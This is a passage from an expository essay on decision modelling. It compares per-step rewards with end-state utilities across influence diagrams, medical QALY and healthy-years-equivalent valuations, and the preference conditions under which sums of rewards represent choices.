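The hospital then opens a transplant programme, after which only 10% stay on dialysis and 40% receive a transplant. This raises the value of the prospects from 0.825 to 0.875. An analyst who kept the parts separate can change two probabilities and recalculate, but one who has only the 0.825 must go back to the expert and also reassess every treatment that sometimes damages the kidneys. The affected judgments may be hard to identify because nobody recorded what the expert was imagining.

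The expert also has to reassess the first decision when only later decisions change. For example, if surgeons start checking observed patients every ten minutes instead of every hour, the utility of observing a bleeding patient rises because someone will notice the bleeding sooner.

Rewards usually stay correct after such changes. A year on dialysis is as unpleasant as it was before the transplant programme opened, so the planner can keep the reward for that year and recalculate the values of states. But this works only if the reward measures something that matters at that step. If the sample robot's penalty represented the risk of a flat battery, a better battery would make the penalty wrong.

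An end-state utility with explicit transition probabilities is just as reusable as a reward. A delivered sample is still worth 1 if someone repairs the slow road. Either number becomes less reusable if the analyst includes later events in it.

Knowing what causes what can limit how many values must be reassessed when a model changes. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes splitting a utility into one term for each variable, equal to the value that the variable adds once its direct effects are known. In one example, an antibiotic affects symptom relief and adverse reactions, which affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. Suppose the original model left out adverse reactions, and doctors then find that the antibiotic causes them in patients with a certain risk factor. The analyst needs a term for adverse reactions and new terms for their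 two causes, the antibiotic and the risk factor, but can keep the terms for symptom relief, length of stay and welfare. A reward is the special case in which a state's term does not depend on what follows.

The split can also reduce the number of judgments needed. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most two direct effects each, Vassend's procedure needs at most 160 judgments, whereas assigning a separate utility to every combination needs 1,048,576. However, the procedure assumes that the model already includes every effect that two of its variables share, and a modeller could miss one, such as the adverse reaction. The result is also purely mathematical, and a question about the value of an antibiotic "given" its effects may be harder to answer than one about a whole outcome.

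### Ten small value nodes or one large one

The form of the utility also affects computation. In the hospital model, each step has 80 combinations of state and treatment, so there are 80^10, or about 10^19, possible ten-step histories. If a single value node has arrows from every state and every treatment, its table needs an entry for each history. A computer filling in a billion entries per second would take about 340 years to complete the table.

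| What the value depends on | Table entries for ten steps |
|---|---|
| The whole history, in one node | about 10^19 |
| One step's state and treatment, in each of ten nodes | 800 |
| The last state, in one node | 20 |
| The class of outcome, in one node | 5 |

Early influence diagrams had only one value node, which made it awkward to represent an MDP. *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) solved this with a super value node, which combines the values of other value nodes, for instance by adding them. When the total is a sum, the graph makes that explicit, so a solver can work on one part at a time. This is dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and reuses their answers. Backward induction is one form of it.

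For example, Sam chooses between partying and relaxing on each of the two remaining weekends. The diagram has one value node for each weekend, which depends only on Sam's health and choice that weekend. A super value node adds the two values.

1. It starts with the last choice, which affects only the second value node. Partying is better whether or not Sam is healthy, so the node's four entries shrink to two, 10 for healthy and 2 for sick. The solver can ignore the first weekend's node, because adding a number that the last choice cannot change does not affect which option is best.
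2. It removes Sam's health on the second weekend by averaging over it. The second value node now depends on health and choice on the first weekend. If Sam is sick on the first weekend, it holds 2.8 for partying and 6 for relaxing.
3. Both value nodes now depend on the same two things, so the solver adds them and picks the better choice. For a sick Sam, the totals are 4.8 for partying and 6 for relaxing, as before.

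The solver worked backwards through an MDP without explicit instructions to do so. With ten weekends, the separate nodes hold 40 entries in total, while a single node for the whole history would hold 1,048,576. With the single node, the solver would also have to find the best last choice for each of 524,288 combinations of earlier choices and states of health, even though that choice depends only on Sam's current health.

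Separate value nodes can also show which information a decision maker can ignore. *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, 1994) describes an oil company that decides whether to test a site, then whether to drill, then how to sell any oil. If a single node holds the total profit, the graph suggests that the test result might matter to the sales policy. If the sales revenue and the costs of testing, drilling and selling each have their own node, the graph shows that the test result no longer matters once the company knows how much oil it has. The solver can then remove the arrow from the test result to the sales decision, which makes the sales policy's table smaller.

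### Later methods

Later solvers extended this by removing variables in an order that keeps each intermediate table small. Dechter's *Bucket Elimination* (1996) does this for a utility that is a sum of parts. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables the solver has to handle together, rather than with the total number.

*From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) explains that the solver generally cannot swap the order of averaging over an uncertain quantity and picking the best action. In the umbrella example, the best choice without a forecast has an expected utility of 70. If the solver picked the best choice for each kind of weather and then averaged, it would get 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, which is the expected utility for someone who knows the weather in advance.

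*Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Shachter and Bhattacharjya, 2010) shows how to convert an influence diagram into a decision circuit, a fixed network of additions, multiplications and maximisations. One pass up the circuit calculates the best expected utility, and a second pass down the circuit calculates how sensitive that result is to each probability and utility. When an expert is unsure of the numbers, these sensitivities show which ones are worth asking about again. The analyst can also change a number and run the circuit again without rebuilding it.

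Earlier decision circuits needed all the values in one node. Shachter and Bhattacharjya added a branching operation that lets parts of the problem with separate values stay separate. In an example with four decisions and four value nodes, branching reduced the circuit from 64,576 connections to 4,664 when every variable had four states, and from 1,668 to 512 when every variable had two. In another example, which had only one value node, branching made almost no difference. Shachter and Bhattacharjya chose the order of the variables to suit the older method, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of branching.

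### When one end node is as cheap

A single value node requires a lot of judgment and computation only if it has many parents. In the ten-step hospital model, an end-state utility has one parent, the last state, and 20 entries. Each step of backward induction covers 20 states, 4 treatments and 20 possible next states, which takes 1,600 multiplications. With rewards, each step takes the same 1,600 multiplications plus 80 additions, so neither form has a meaningful computational advantage here.

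Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* that any diagram whose utility is a sum over several value nodes is equivalent to one with a single value node. That node has only one parent, a yes-or-no variable.

A lottery can represent the sum of the rewards. Suppose a robot earns rewards of 10, 0 and 10 over three steps, on a scale from 0 to 10. The lottery picks one of the three steps at random and awards a prize with probability equal to that step's reward divided by 10. The chance of the prize is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the prize is worth 30, the lottery's expected value is 20, the sum of the rewards.

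Mauá and colleagues carry out this random draw with a chain of extra yes-or-no variables. The chain adds at most three variables to any group that the solver handles together, so each group has at most eight times as many combinations. The amount of computation therefore depends much less on the number of value nodes than on how the diagram connects the variables. The method requires just as much judgment, because someone still has to supply every reward to set the probabilities in the lottery.

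### Grouping the parts that interact

An analyst can group the parts of a course of events that affect each other's value, assign each group a utility, and add up the utilities. This is a middle option between assigning one utility to the whole course and a separate number to each part. Bacchus and Grove use a condition called conditional additive independence to describe when this sum is valid.

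Imagine that a laboratory judges each robot delivery by the sample's condition, the arrival time and the charge left in the robot's battery. Lateness matters only if the sample is intact. A low battery matters more after a late arrival, because the robot has less time to recharge before its next job. But once the arrival time is fixed, the value of an intact sample does not depend on the battery. The utility is then

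u(condition, arrival, battery) = f(condition, arrival) + g(arrival, battery)

These are possible values for f and g:

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| f: intact sample | 80 | 50 |
| f: spoiled sample | 0 | 0 |
| g: full battery | 20 | 20 |
| g: low battery | 15 | 0 |

An intact sample that arrives on time with a full battery scores 80 + 20 = 100. A spoiled one that arrives late with a low battery scores 0.

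The analyst can test this independence condition by offering the laboratory pairs of gambles. Suppose the arrival is late. The first gamble gives an even chance of "intact and full" or "spoiled and low", so its expected utility is (70 + 0)/2 = 35. The second gives an even chance of "intact and low" or "spoiled and full", so its expected utility is (50 + 20)/2 = 35. Both gambles give the same chances of an intact sample and a full battery, and differ only in how these results are paired. If the laboratory is indifferent between the two gambles in every such pair, whatever the arrival time, then condition and battery are conditionally additively independent given arrival.

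Condition and arrival fail the same test. With a full battery, an even chance of "intact and on time" or "spoiled and late" is worth 60, while an even chance of "intact and late" or "spoiled and on time" is worth 45. The laboratory values punctuality more when the sample is intact, so three separate scores could not represent its preferences.

With two levels for each attribute, f and g together need eight entries, one for each possible outcome. But with five levels each, the two tables need 50 entries instead of 125. For a chain of ten five-level attributes in which only neighbours interact, the tables need 225 entries instead of almost ten million.

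Bacchus and Grove show how to find the groups from a graph. The analyst draws a line between two attributes unless they are conditionally additively independent given all the others. Each set of fully connected attributes that can't be enlarged becomes a group, and the utility is a sum of one function per group. With ordinary rewards, each step's state and action form a separate group, while a utility for the whole history has a single group containing every state and action.

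The graph can fail to show some simple structures. If a utility has the form f(x,y) + g(y,z) + h(x,z), every pair interacts, and the graph puts all three attributes in one group. A more general condition covers this case, but Bacchus and Grove think trying to discover it directly is probably unreasonable. I expect the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, with conditional independence in a problem with dozens of attributes.

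Grouping also reduces computation. To find the expected utility, a solver needs only the probabilities of the combinations within each group. If it already calculates those probabilities to work out what is likely to happen, finding the expected utility takes almost no extra computation.

### The cost of remembering

A problem with a very simple utility can still be hard, because a policy can also depend on a long history. Zhang's example is a model for treating acute abdominal pain over ten points in time, in which the last decision depends on 69 earlier observations and decisions. If each has two possible values, the policy for that decision needs a table with 2^69 entries, or about 6 × 10^20. Assuming that only the most recent period matters reduces the table to 8,192 entries.

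*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) uses the example of a pig breeder. A vet tests a pig each month for three months and can inject it with a drug for 100 kroner. In the fourth month, the pig sells for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. The utility covers both individual steps and the final outcome, with a cost for each injection and a value for the sale. Each of these four value nodes has only one parent.

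The last decision is easy if the breeder knows the probability q that the pig is ill. An injection raises the chance of a healthy pig at sale by 10 percentage points if the pig is healthy now, and by 40 points if it is ill. Since a healthy pig sells for 700 kroner more, the injection is worth 70 + 210q kroner. It therefore pays for itself when q is above about 0.14.

But q depends on all the earlier tests and injections. A table of what to do at the third visit has 32 rows, one for each combination of test results and earlier treatments. A table for an eleventh visit would have over two million. If the breeder keeps no records and looks only at the latest test, each table has two rows.

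Forgetting makes the tables smaller but can make the best policy harder to find, because the solver may no longer be able to settle one decision at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method improves each decision in turn while holding the others fixed, so it can stop at a policy that could be improved only by changing several decisions at once. Mauá and colleagues note that problems with limited memory can be computationally hard even when the diagram is very simple and has a single value node.

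Another solution is to remember q instead of the full history. Standard influence-diagram methods track histories, and in 2021 the best of them could handle only a few decisions. Methods for partially observable MDPs, in which the decision maker cannot see the true state, instead track the probability of each state and cope better with many steps. The algorithm in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams* (Hansen, 2021) can track histories, state probabilities or a mixture of both, so it can also solve problems in which a reward depends on earlier events.

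More recent work has made problems with few decisions and many uncertain quantities easier to solve. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) translates an influence diagram into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. The method groups all the courses of events that look the same to the decision maker, since the decisions must be the same in each.

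In the test problems, an operator can inspect a turbine and then maintain it. With three possible levels for each uncertain quantity, the new method solved all 50 problems in an average of 7.5 seconds. An older method solved 44 within the one-hour limit, averaging 326 seconds on those. With five levels, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took about six minutes. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of quantities that the decision maker observes, and problems with many decisions and few uncertain quantities remain difficult.

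A medical emergency with one or two urgent decisions is structured much like the turbine problem, so computing time is now a weaker reason to replace a detailed model with u(A,H,t). But someone still has to supply the detailed model's numbers. Terho and colleagues generated their probabilities at random, whereas a hospital would need to get them from records or experts. Finer detail makes this much harder, because a quantity with two causes needs 18 free probabilities if it and its causes each have three levels, and 180 if they each have six.

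## Health decisions: adding up periods or valuing whole paths

Health economists have asked people to value the same illnesses both as a series of periods and as a whole. The two valuations often differ, and it is not always clear which to believe.

### A weight for each year of life

The usual measure in medicine is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* dates the term to the early 1970s and the first proposal to use the measure in cost-effectiveness analysis to 1977.

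The total is the sum of each health state's weight multiplied by the time spent in it. Someone who lives for 4 years at a weight of 0.5 and then for 6 years at 0.9 has 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4 QALYs. The weights can come from standard gambles or from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as a longer period in the state. If 8 healthy years are as good as 10 years with leg pain, the weight for leg pain is 0.8.

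In a Markov model of a disease, the weight is the reward for one year in a state. Suppose a patient has two years left and is in a state with weight 0.5, and a treatment gives a 25% chance of reaching a state with weight 0.9 next year. The value of the patient's current state is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.1 QALYs.

Analysts can also put such totals at the ends of a decision tree. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Newborn Screening for Metachromatic Leukodystrophy* does this for an inherited disease that gradually destroys a child's ability to move. The lifetime QALYs at the ends of its tree, which covers whether to screen newborns, come from an eight-state model of the disease. Nobody judged those outcomes as wholes, even though the tree looks like a direct valuation of them.

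The weights can change a decision. *The valuation of health outcomes* (Krabbe, 1998) gives the example of a 65-year-old man with cancer of the larynx who can have radiation or surgery. Surgery gives a slightly longer life expectancy, 12.17 years compared with 11.86, but takes away his natural voice. Radiation gives 8.41 years with natural speech and 3.45 with artificial speech, averaged over the chances of a recurrence. With weights of 0.93 for natural speech and 0.75 for artificial speech, radiation is worth 8.41 × 0.93 + 3.45 × 0.75 = 10.41 QALYs and surgery only 12.17 × 0.75 = 9.13.

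A plain sum ignores the order of events. Six years at 0.9 followed by four at 0.5 also come to 7.4 QALYs. Discounting makes the order matter, but it always favours having the good years early. At 5% a year, with the first year at full value, the path with the good years first is worth 6.19 and the path with the bad years first is worth 5.81. Neither calculation can represent the preference of a patient who would rather have the bad years first.

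### When a QALY total is a utility

If an analyst uses QALYs to choose between risky treatments, the totals should rank gambles as the patient would. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, derived utilities for length of life and health from conditions on preferences. Bleichrodt (1995), in *QALYs and HYEs*, lists the three conditions that lead to the simple QALY when a person's health stays constant:

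- **Utility independence.** Choices between gambles on health do not depend on the length of life, and choices between gambles on length of life do not depend on health. If 10 years with leg pain are as good as a 90% chance of 10 healthy years, then 5 years with leg pain are as good as a 90% chance of 5 healthy years. In both gambles the alternative is immediate death.
- **Constant proportional trade-off.** Someone who would give up 2 of 10 remaining years to be free of pain would give up 4 of 20.
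- **Risk neutrality.** Ten years for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 20 years or immediate death.

The last condition is hard to believe, and Bleichrodt cites a study of lung cancer patients who were averse to such risks. The proportional trade-off is not much better supported. When Pliskin and colleagues asked 30 time trade-off questions, only 9 answers fitted it, and in 5 of those the person refused to give up any time. *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (Sackett and Torrance, 1978) likewise found that the value of a day in a given state varied with how long the state lasted.

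Very poor health causes a more basic problem. Bleichrodt describes a study by Sutherland and colleagues in which most people preferred three months in a highly dysfunctional state to immediate death. But for the worst states, most preferred immediate death to living in them for eight years. No constant weight can represent both answers, because a positive weight adds value every month and a negative weight subtracts it.

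If health changes over time, the sum also requires additive independence between periods, which can be tested with pairs of gambles, as with the robot's deliveries. Suppose a patient's remaining life has two halves, each either good or bad. One treatment gives an even chance of two good halves or two bad ones. Another gives an even chance of "good then bad" or "bad then good". A person with additive preferences is indifferent between them, but Bleichrodt expected most people to prefer the second because it rules out a life that is bad throughout. The simplest QALY also requires that the person value health states the same way at every age and give every year equal weight.

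Bleichrodt suggested a compromise in which the analyst multiplies terms for the periods instead of adding them. Suppose two good halves have utility 1, two bad ones have utility 0, and one good half has utility 0.6 whenever it comes. The treatment that guarantees one good half is then worth 0.6, and the all-or-nothing treatment is worth 0.5. The multiplicative form can represent this preference for the guaranteed treatment and needs only a few more questions than the QALY, but it cannot represent every effect of one period on another.

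### Healthy-years equivalents

Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, argued that QALYs only partly reflect a person's preferences and can therefore favour the treatment the person likes less. They proposed valuing the entire health path instead. The healthy-years equivalent (HYE) of a path is the number of years in full health, followed by death, that the person considers equally good. Like the acute-challenge lottery, the HYE covers everything that happens after the decision.

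In *The Healthy-years Equivalents* (1991), Mehrez and Gafni propose finding this number with two lottery questions. Wakker's *A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents* (1996) illustrates the questions with a patient who faces five years of hoarseness and then five years without speech.

1. The interviewer finds a gamble that is as good as the path, such as a 97% chance of 10 healthy years and a 3% chance of immediate death.
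2. The interviewer finds the number of healthy years that is as good as this gamble, such as 9.5.

The HYE of the path is 9.5 years. At no point does the patient value hoarseness or muteness separately.

Wakker objected that the gamble is unnecessary. If the path is as good as the gamble, and the gamble is as good as 9.5 healthy years, then the path is as good as 9.5 healthy years. The interviewer could have found that number directly by asking a time trade-off question about the whole path.

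Mehrez and Gafni replied with an imaginary patient for whom the methods disagree. For this patient, 15 years of dialysis are equivalent to 8 healthy years according to the lotteries, but to 11 according to the direct question. But the patient would then be indifferent between 8 and 11 healthy years while also preferring 11, which violates the utility theory that HYEs are based on. Real people do give inconsistent answers, but Wakker expected the lotteries to make the problem worse, because known biases in both questions push the HYE upwards.

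Some critics went further and argued that HYEs were the same as QALYs based on time trade-offs. Bleichrodt convincingly replied that a time trade-off for "hoarse, then mute" values that particular path. The QALY calculation instead uses separate weights for hoarseness and muteness, and assumes that they still apply when the durations change or the states follow one another. The results are certain to agree only if the conditions for QALYs hold. So Wakker's objection is a reason to drop the lotteries, but not the idea of valuing whole paths.

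HYEs also differ from utilities in that averaging them ignores the patient's dislike of risk. In Wakker's example, the patient considers the gamble as good as 9.5 healthy years, but its average is 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 healthy years, so an analyst who averaged HYEs would overrate it by 0.2 years. Wakker recommends calculating with the underlying utilities and using HYEs to explain the results, since "9.5 healthy years" means more to a patient than "a utility of 0.97".

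The biggest practical obstacle to valuing whole paths is the number of them. With four health states, adding up periods takes only four weights, but over ten periods there are more than a million possible paths. Mehrez and Gafni proposed an approximation for complicated cases, but as Bleichrodt points out, it loses some of the theoretical advantage that justified asking the extra questions. Separate weights for each health state also fit more easily into a Markov model.

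Limiting the path to one year makes the task more manageable. *Feasibility and reliability of the annual profile method* (Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, 2008) reports that respondents gave fairly stable answers when they valued the same one-year paths again. For the time trade-off, the test-retest coefficient was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect reliability.

### The same illness valued both ways

*A Head-to-Head Comparison of the Standard Quality-Adjusted Life Year Model* (Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel, 2021), a later study by the same researchers, compared QALY totals with valuations of whole years. First, 82 members of the Dutch public valued six conditions as if each lasted all year. The researchers multiplied each loss by the condition's real duration to get a QALY total. Two weeks later, the respondents valued each condition shown at its real length within a calendar year of otherwise good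 health. Both tasks asked how much healthy time they would give up to avoid the condition.

The whole-year judgments gave a lower value for all six conditions, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the wrist fracture. For the other five conditions, the difference averaged 0.04 QALYs, or about 15 healthy days. The table converts the mean values into days.

| Condition | Days ill | Healthy days lost, from state weights | Healthy days lost, from whole-year judgments |
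|---|---|---|---|
| Acute tonsillitis | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe gastrointestinal disorder | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Migraine, monthly | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Concussion | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrist fracture | 122 | 19 | 20 |
| Severe depression | 183 | 97 | 135 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that QALYs underestimate the harm of short illnesses. That may be true, but the whole-year answers look odd too. On average, respondents gave up 16 healthy days to avoid 12 days of migraine. Taken literally, this means that a day with migraine is worse than losing the day altogether. Perhaps respondents were counting the worry between attacks and the plans that a migraine can ruin. They may also have reacted to the word "migraine" and paid little attention to the number of days. A minority may have raised the averages considerably, since 14% of respondents reported at least ten times as much loss in the whole-year task.

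The state weights also have a problem, because valuing tonsillitis as a state required respondents to imagine a full year of it, which doesn't happen. About 21% found the states hard to imagine, compared with 6% for the whole years. Respondents also agreed more about the whole years (a coefficient of 0.53) than about the states (0.18). This is an advantage of valuing whole years, though respondents would also agree if they all neglected duration.

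Brazier, Dolan and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern in *Does the whole equal the sum of the parts?*. They used a standard gamble to have 49 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a fluctuating illness, value five states and four longer paths. Shortening the time with symptoms improved the value of a path by less than the sum of the state values predicted, but the differences were small. Brazier and colleagues list neglect of duration, the order of the states and a preference for earlier benefits as possible explanations.

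A gap between the two values does not show which condition failed, or whether any did. Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, point out that such comparisons usually assume a constant discount rate, but many people do not discount at a constant rate. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so people may use different shortcuts. Standard gambles tend to give values that are too high. This error affects a whole-path value once but affects a sum through every state, so the sum can be higher even if the person's preferences are additive.

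Krabbe's study of laryngeal cancer also asked participants to choose a treatment, which can help to settle disagreements between the two methods. Twenty-four former patients and 24 volunteers valued the states after treatment and full descriptions of radiation and surgery, including their risks and side effects. Krabbe combined the state values with survival figures to calculate which treatment each person should prefer. The two methods gave nearly the same result for the group but often disagreed about individuals. Participants then chose a treatment, and the calculated preferences matched their choices well. With 48 people this is modest evidence, but it counts against treating the whole-path value as correct whenever it differs from the sum.

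### The weight of the ending

A person who values a whole path can give too much weight to how it ends. Krabbe and Bonsel (1998), in *Sequence Effects, Health Profiles, and the QALY Model*, tested the effect of order by having 104 students value 13 health states in two sessions. In the first session, the students compared ten years in each state against a path of some good years followed by some very bad ones. In the second, the bad years came first.

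One health state combined severe mobility problems with some difficulty in self-care and everyday activities. The students considered ten years in this state as good as seven good years followed by three very bad ones. If they discounted the future at 5% a year, they should have needed eight good years when the good years came last, but they needed only 6.5. The students needed fewer good years than predicted for six of the 13 states, and the other seven matched the prediction.

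This suggests a preference for happy endings, but the size of the effect depends on the discount rate, which Krabbe and Bonsel did not measure separately. They chose the rate that brought the two sets of answers closest together. The bad-years-first questions always came second, so practice could explain some of the change. Most students showed no consistent preference about order. About 3% consistently favoured a happy ending and 6% consistently wanted the best years first.

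Caring about the ending may be reasonable. Krabbe suggests that poor health may be easier to bear when people expect to recover, and that good health may be less enjoyable when they expect to decline. If so, the later years affect what the earlier ones are like, and a fixed weight for each health state misses this effect.

The final outcome may also last much longer than what came before. Kuppermann, in *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice*, reports that women gave a pregnancy loss a utility of 0.91 to 0.93 if they later had a child and 0.84 to 0.86 if they did not. Whether the loss came in the first or second trimester made no difference. Adding up the value of each period could produce the same pattern, because having a child affects decades of later life.

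Making a path worse clearly should not raise its value. Suppose one patient has a month of severe pain and then recovers, while another has the same month followed by a week of mild pain. The second patient is worse off, but someone who judges each illness by its last few days could rate the second one as better. Adding up the value of each period avoids this error as long as mild pain has a lower weight than full health. An interviewer can check for the error by showing both paths side by side, and for neglect of duration by doubling the days of illness to see whether the answer changes by a sensible amount.

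### Averages and individuals

Bleichrodt and Filko tested additivity directly instead of comparing sums with whole-path values. They asked 60 students to choose between gambles on lives with three 20-year periods, and analysed the answers of 57. In one pair of questions, one option gave moderate pain and anxiety in the first period for certain. The other gave full health with probability p and otherwise a worse state, which also included difficulties with self-care and everyday activities.

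The first two questions differed only in what happened in the second period. Within each question, the second period had the same probabilities under both options. If preferences are additive, the second period cancels out, and a student should be indifferent at the same p in both questions.

The median p hardly changed in any of the three tests, but individual answers changed much more. Only 12 of the 57 students stayed within 0.13 in all three tests, and 11 changed by more than that in every test. The interview method alone could not explain such large differences, and when students answered two of the questions again, their answers typically moved by only 0.04 to 0.06. Some students needed a higher p in the second question and others a lower one, so their departures from additivity largely cancelled out in the median.

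The weaker condition behind the multiplicative utility did better. With the same margin of 0.13, 35 students met it in at least three of four tests. But Bleichrodt and Filko used only mild and moderate states, so their results provide little evidence about the severe conditions in which people reach the limit of what they can endure.

In *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) found a similar split between averages and individuals among 121 pregnant women choosing between two prenatal tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. The women rated sequences of events that could follow the tests, and also rated the separate outcomes. The separate ratings predicted an individual woman's rating of a sequence poorly, but they explained 82% to 85% of the variation in the average ratings. The researchers fitted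 the weights to the data instead of using durations, so the result shows that some weighted sum can predict average ratings well, but doesn't establish that the QALY sum would.

Tsuchiya and Dolan (2005), in *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, reviewed the earlier literature and found that both the duration and the order of health states affect people's preferences, with much variation between individuals. So it makes sense to ask a patient choosing a treatment about the whole path, as Kuppermann and colleagues recommend, and to check the answer for the errors above. QALYs are much easier to defend when a health service has to value thousands of paths for a whole population.

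Even then, the averages sometimes differ, and small differences can matter when a condition is common. According to *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer*, Australia's drug reimbursement committee probably accepts costs of AU$45,000 to AU$60,000 per QALY. At those rates, preventing all 12 days of migraine in Janssen and colleagues' example would be worth AU$585 to AU$780 per patient per year if the value is calculated by summing, and AU$1,980 to AU$2,640 if it is based on judgments of the whole year.

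## Which preferences rewards and end-state utilities can represent

A QALY total matches a patient's choices only if the patient's preferences meet certain conditions, and the same is true of a sum of rewards in any sequential decision problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives these conditions. It starts with preferences that can take almost any form and adds conditions one at a time. Each condition makes the preferences easier to write down but excludes some that a sensible person might hold.

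### One number for each trajectory

Suppose a person compares gambles on trajectories, such as an even chance of either of two delivery runs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that these comparisons meet the four standard conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons contain no cycles. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble with A and C as its two possible results is exactly as good as B. (An interviewer using the standard gamble looks for the probability in that gamble.) Under independence, mixing the same chance of a third result into two gambles does not change which is better.

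These conditions give each trajectory a utility, but the utilities of similar trajectories can be unrelated. Two delivery runs that differ only in the robot's last turn could have utilities of 0 and 100. A person would therefore have to rate every possible run separately. The best policy might also depend on the whole past, even when the past has no effect on what can happen next.

### Ignoring the past

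The next condition, memorylessness, requires that a person's ranking of the possible futures from a state not depend on how the process got there. If L and M are gambles on what happens after state s, and τ is a trajectory that ends in s, then "τ followed by L" is at least as good as "τ followed by M" exactly when L is at least as good as M. Someone who prefers pasta to curry for dinner, except after pasta for lunch, violates this condition unless the state records what they had for lunch.

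Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences are memoryless exactly when the utility has the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

Here t is a single transition (a state, an action and the next state), and τ is the trajectory that follows it. Each transition has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), which scales the utility of τ. A trajectory with no steps has utility 0.

In the proof, we score each gamble that could follow t twice, once by itself and once with t placed in front. If the past does not affect the ranking, both sets of scores put the gambles in the same order. Two expected-utility scales that put every gamble in the same order can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The change of zero point is r(t), and the change of unit is m(t).

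Rewards with multipliers can represent some preferences that sums of rewards cannot. The patient described earlier assigns utility 1 to two good halves of life, 0.6 to one good half in either order, and 0 to two bad halves. Suppose a good half has a reward of 1 and multiplies any later reward by 2/3, while a bad half has a reward of 0 and leaves later rewards unchanged. Two good halves then total 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3, one good half totals 1 in either order, and two bad halves total 0. Dividing these totals by 5/3 gives the patient's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.

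The planner can still use backward induction by applying the multiplier to the later value. The best policy depends only on the current state, because the past adds a constant to the utility and scales the rest by a positive number, and neither affects which action is best.

A discount factor is a multiplier that is the same for every transition. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can be too restrictive. In the main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes where the agent jumps down after a while.

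With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes imply that staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and their order is wrong for every fixed discount factor below 1. This happens because a single reward, for taking a step along the middle path, has to account for both the value of staying there briefly before jumping and the value of staying there forever. Giving that step its own multiplier adds the second number needed to fit both values.

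### Adding up the steps

Ordinary rewards, without discounting, require every multiplier to be 1. For this, the past must not affect how much better one future is than another, as well as which one is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call this condition additivity and express it with gambles. Compare these two:

- with probability p, τ₁ followed by L; otherwise N
- with probability p, τ₁ followed by M; otherwise K

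Replacing τ₁ in both gambles with any other trajectory that ends in the same state must not change which gamble is better. If N and K are the same, this condition reduces to memorylessness. If they differ, the person must weigh the difference between L and M against the difference between N and K, so the size of each difference matters.

The proof that every multiplier is then 1 takes only a few lines. Imagine a coin flip that gives τ on heads and nothing on tails. Putting t in front of the heads result must be exactly as good as putting it in front of the tails result:

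½ [r(t) + m(t) u(τ)] + ½ × 0 = ½ u(τ) + ½ r(t)

So m(t) u(τ) = u(τ), which means m(t) is 1 unless u(τ) is 0. If everything that can follow t has utility 0, the multiplier makes no difference, so it can be set to 1.

The rewards are then fixed except for their unit. Doubling all of them changes nothing, but adding 1 to each would favour longer trajectories.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. Together with memorylessness, they could replace it with a simpler coin-flip condition, which they trace to work by Meyer in 1976. It is a general version of the test for health that compares an all-or-nothing treatment with one that guarantees a good half. Let g₁ and b₁ be the rewards for a good and a bad first period, and g₂ and b₂ those for the second. The two gambles have these expected totals:

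two good or two bad: ½(g₁ + g₂) + ½(b₁ + b₂)

good then bad, or bad then good: ½(g₁ + b₂) + ½(b₁ + g₂)

Both lines contain the same four terms, so additive rewards imply indifference between the two gambles, whatever the numbers are. Discounting by a fixed amount per period doesn't change this, because it only changes the sizes of g₂ and b₂. The patient with multipliers gets 0.83 from the all-or-nothing gamble and 1 from the mixed one, and no set of per-period rewards could reproduce that preference.

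The test applies only if the good and bad first periods end in the same state. A two-stage rocket is worthless unless both stages work, so its owner would much rather have an even chance of two successes or two failures than a guarantee of exactly one success. This preference does not rule out ordinary rewards, because the rocket is in a different state after a failed first stage than after a successful one.

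### When only the result matters

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh introduce their most restrictive condition, path-obliviousness, by contrasting two kinds of sport. Only the result counts in chess, freestyle swimming and tennis, while the way an athlete performs also matters in gymnastics, figure skating and diving.

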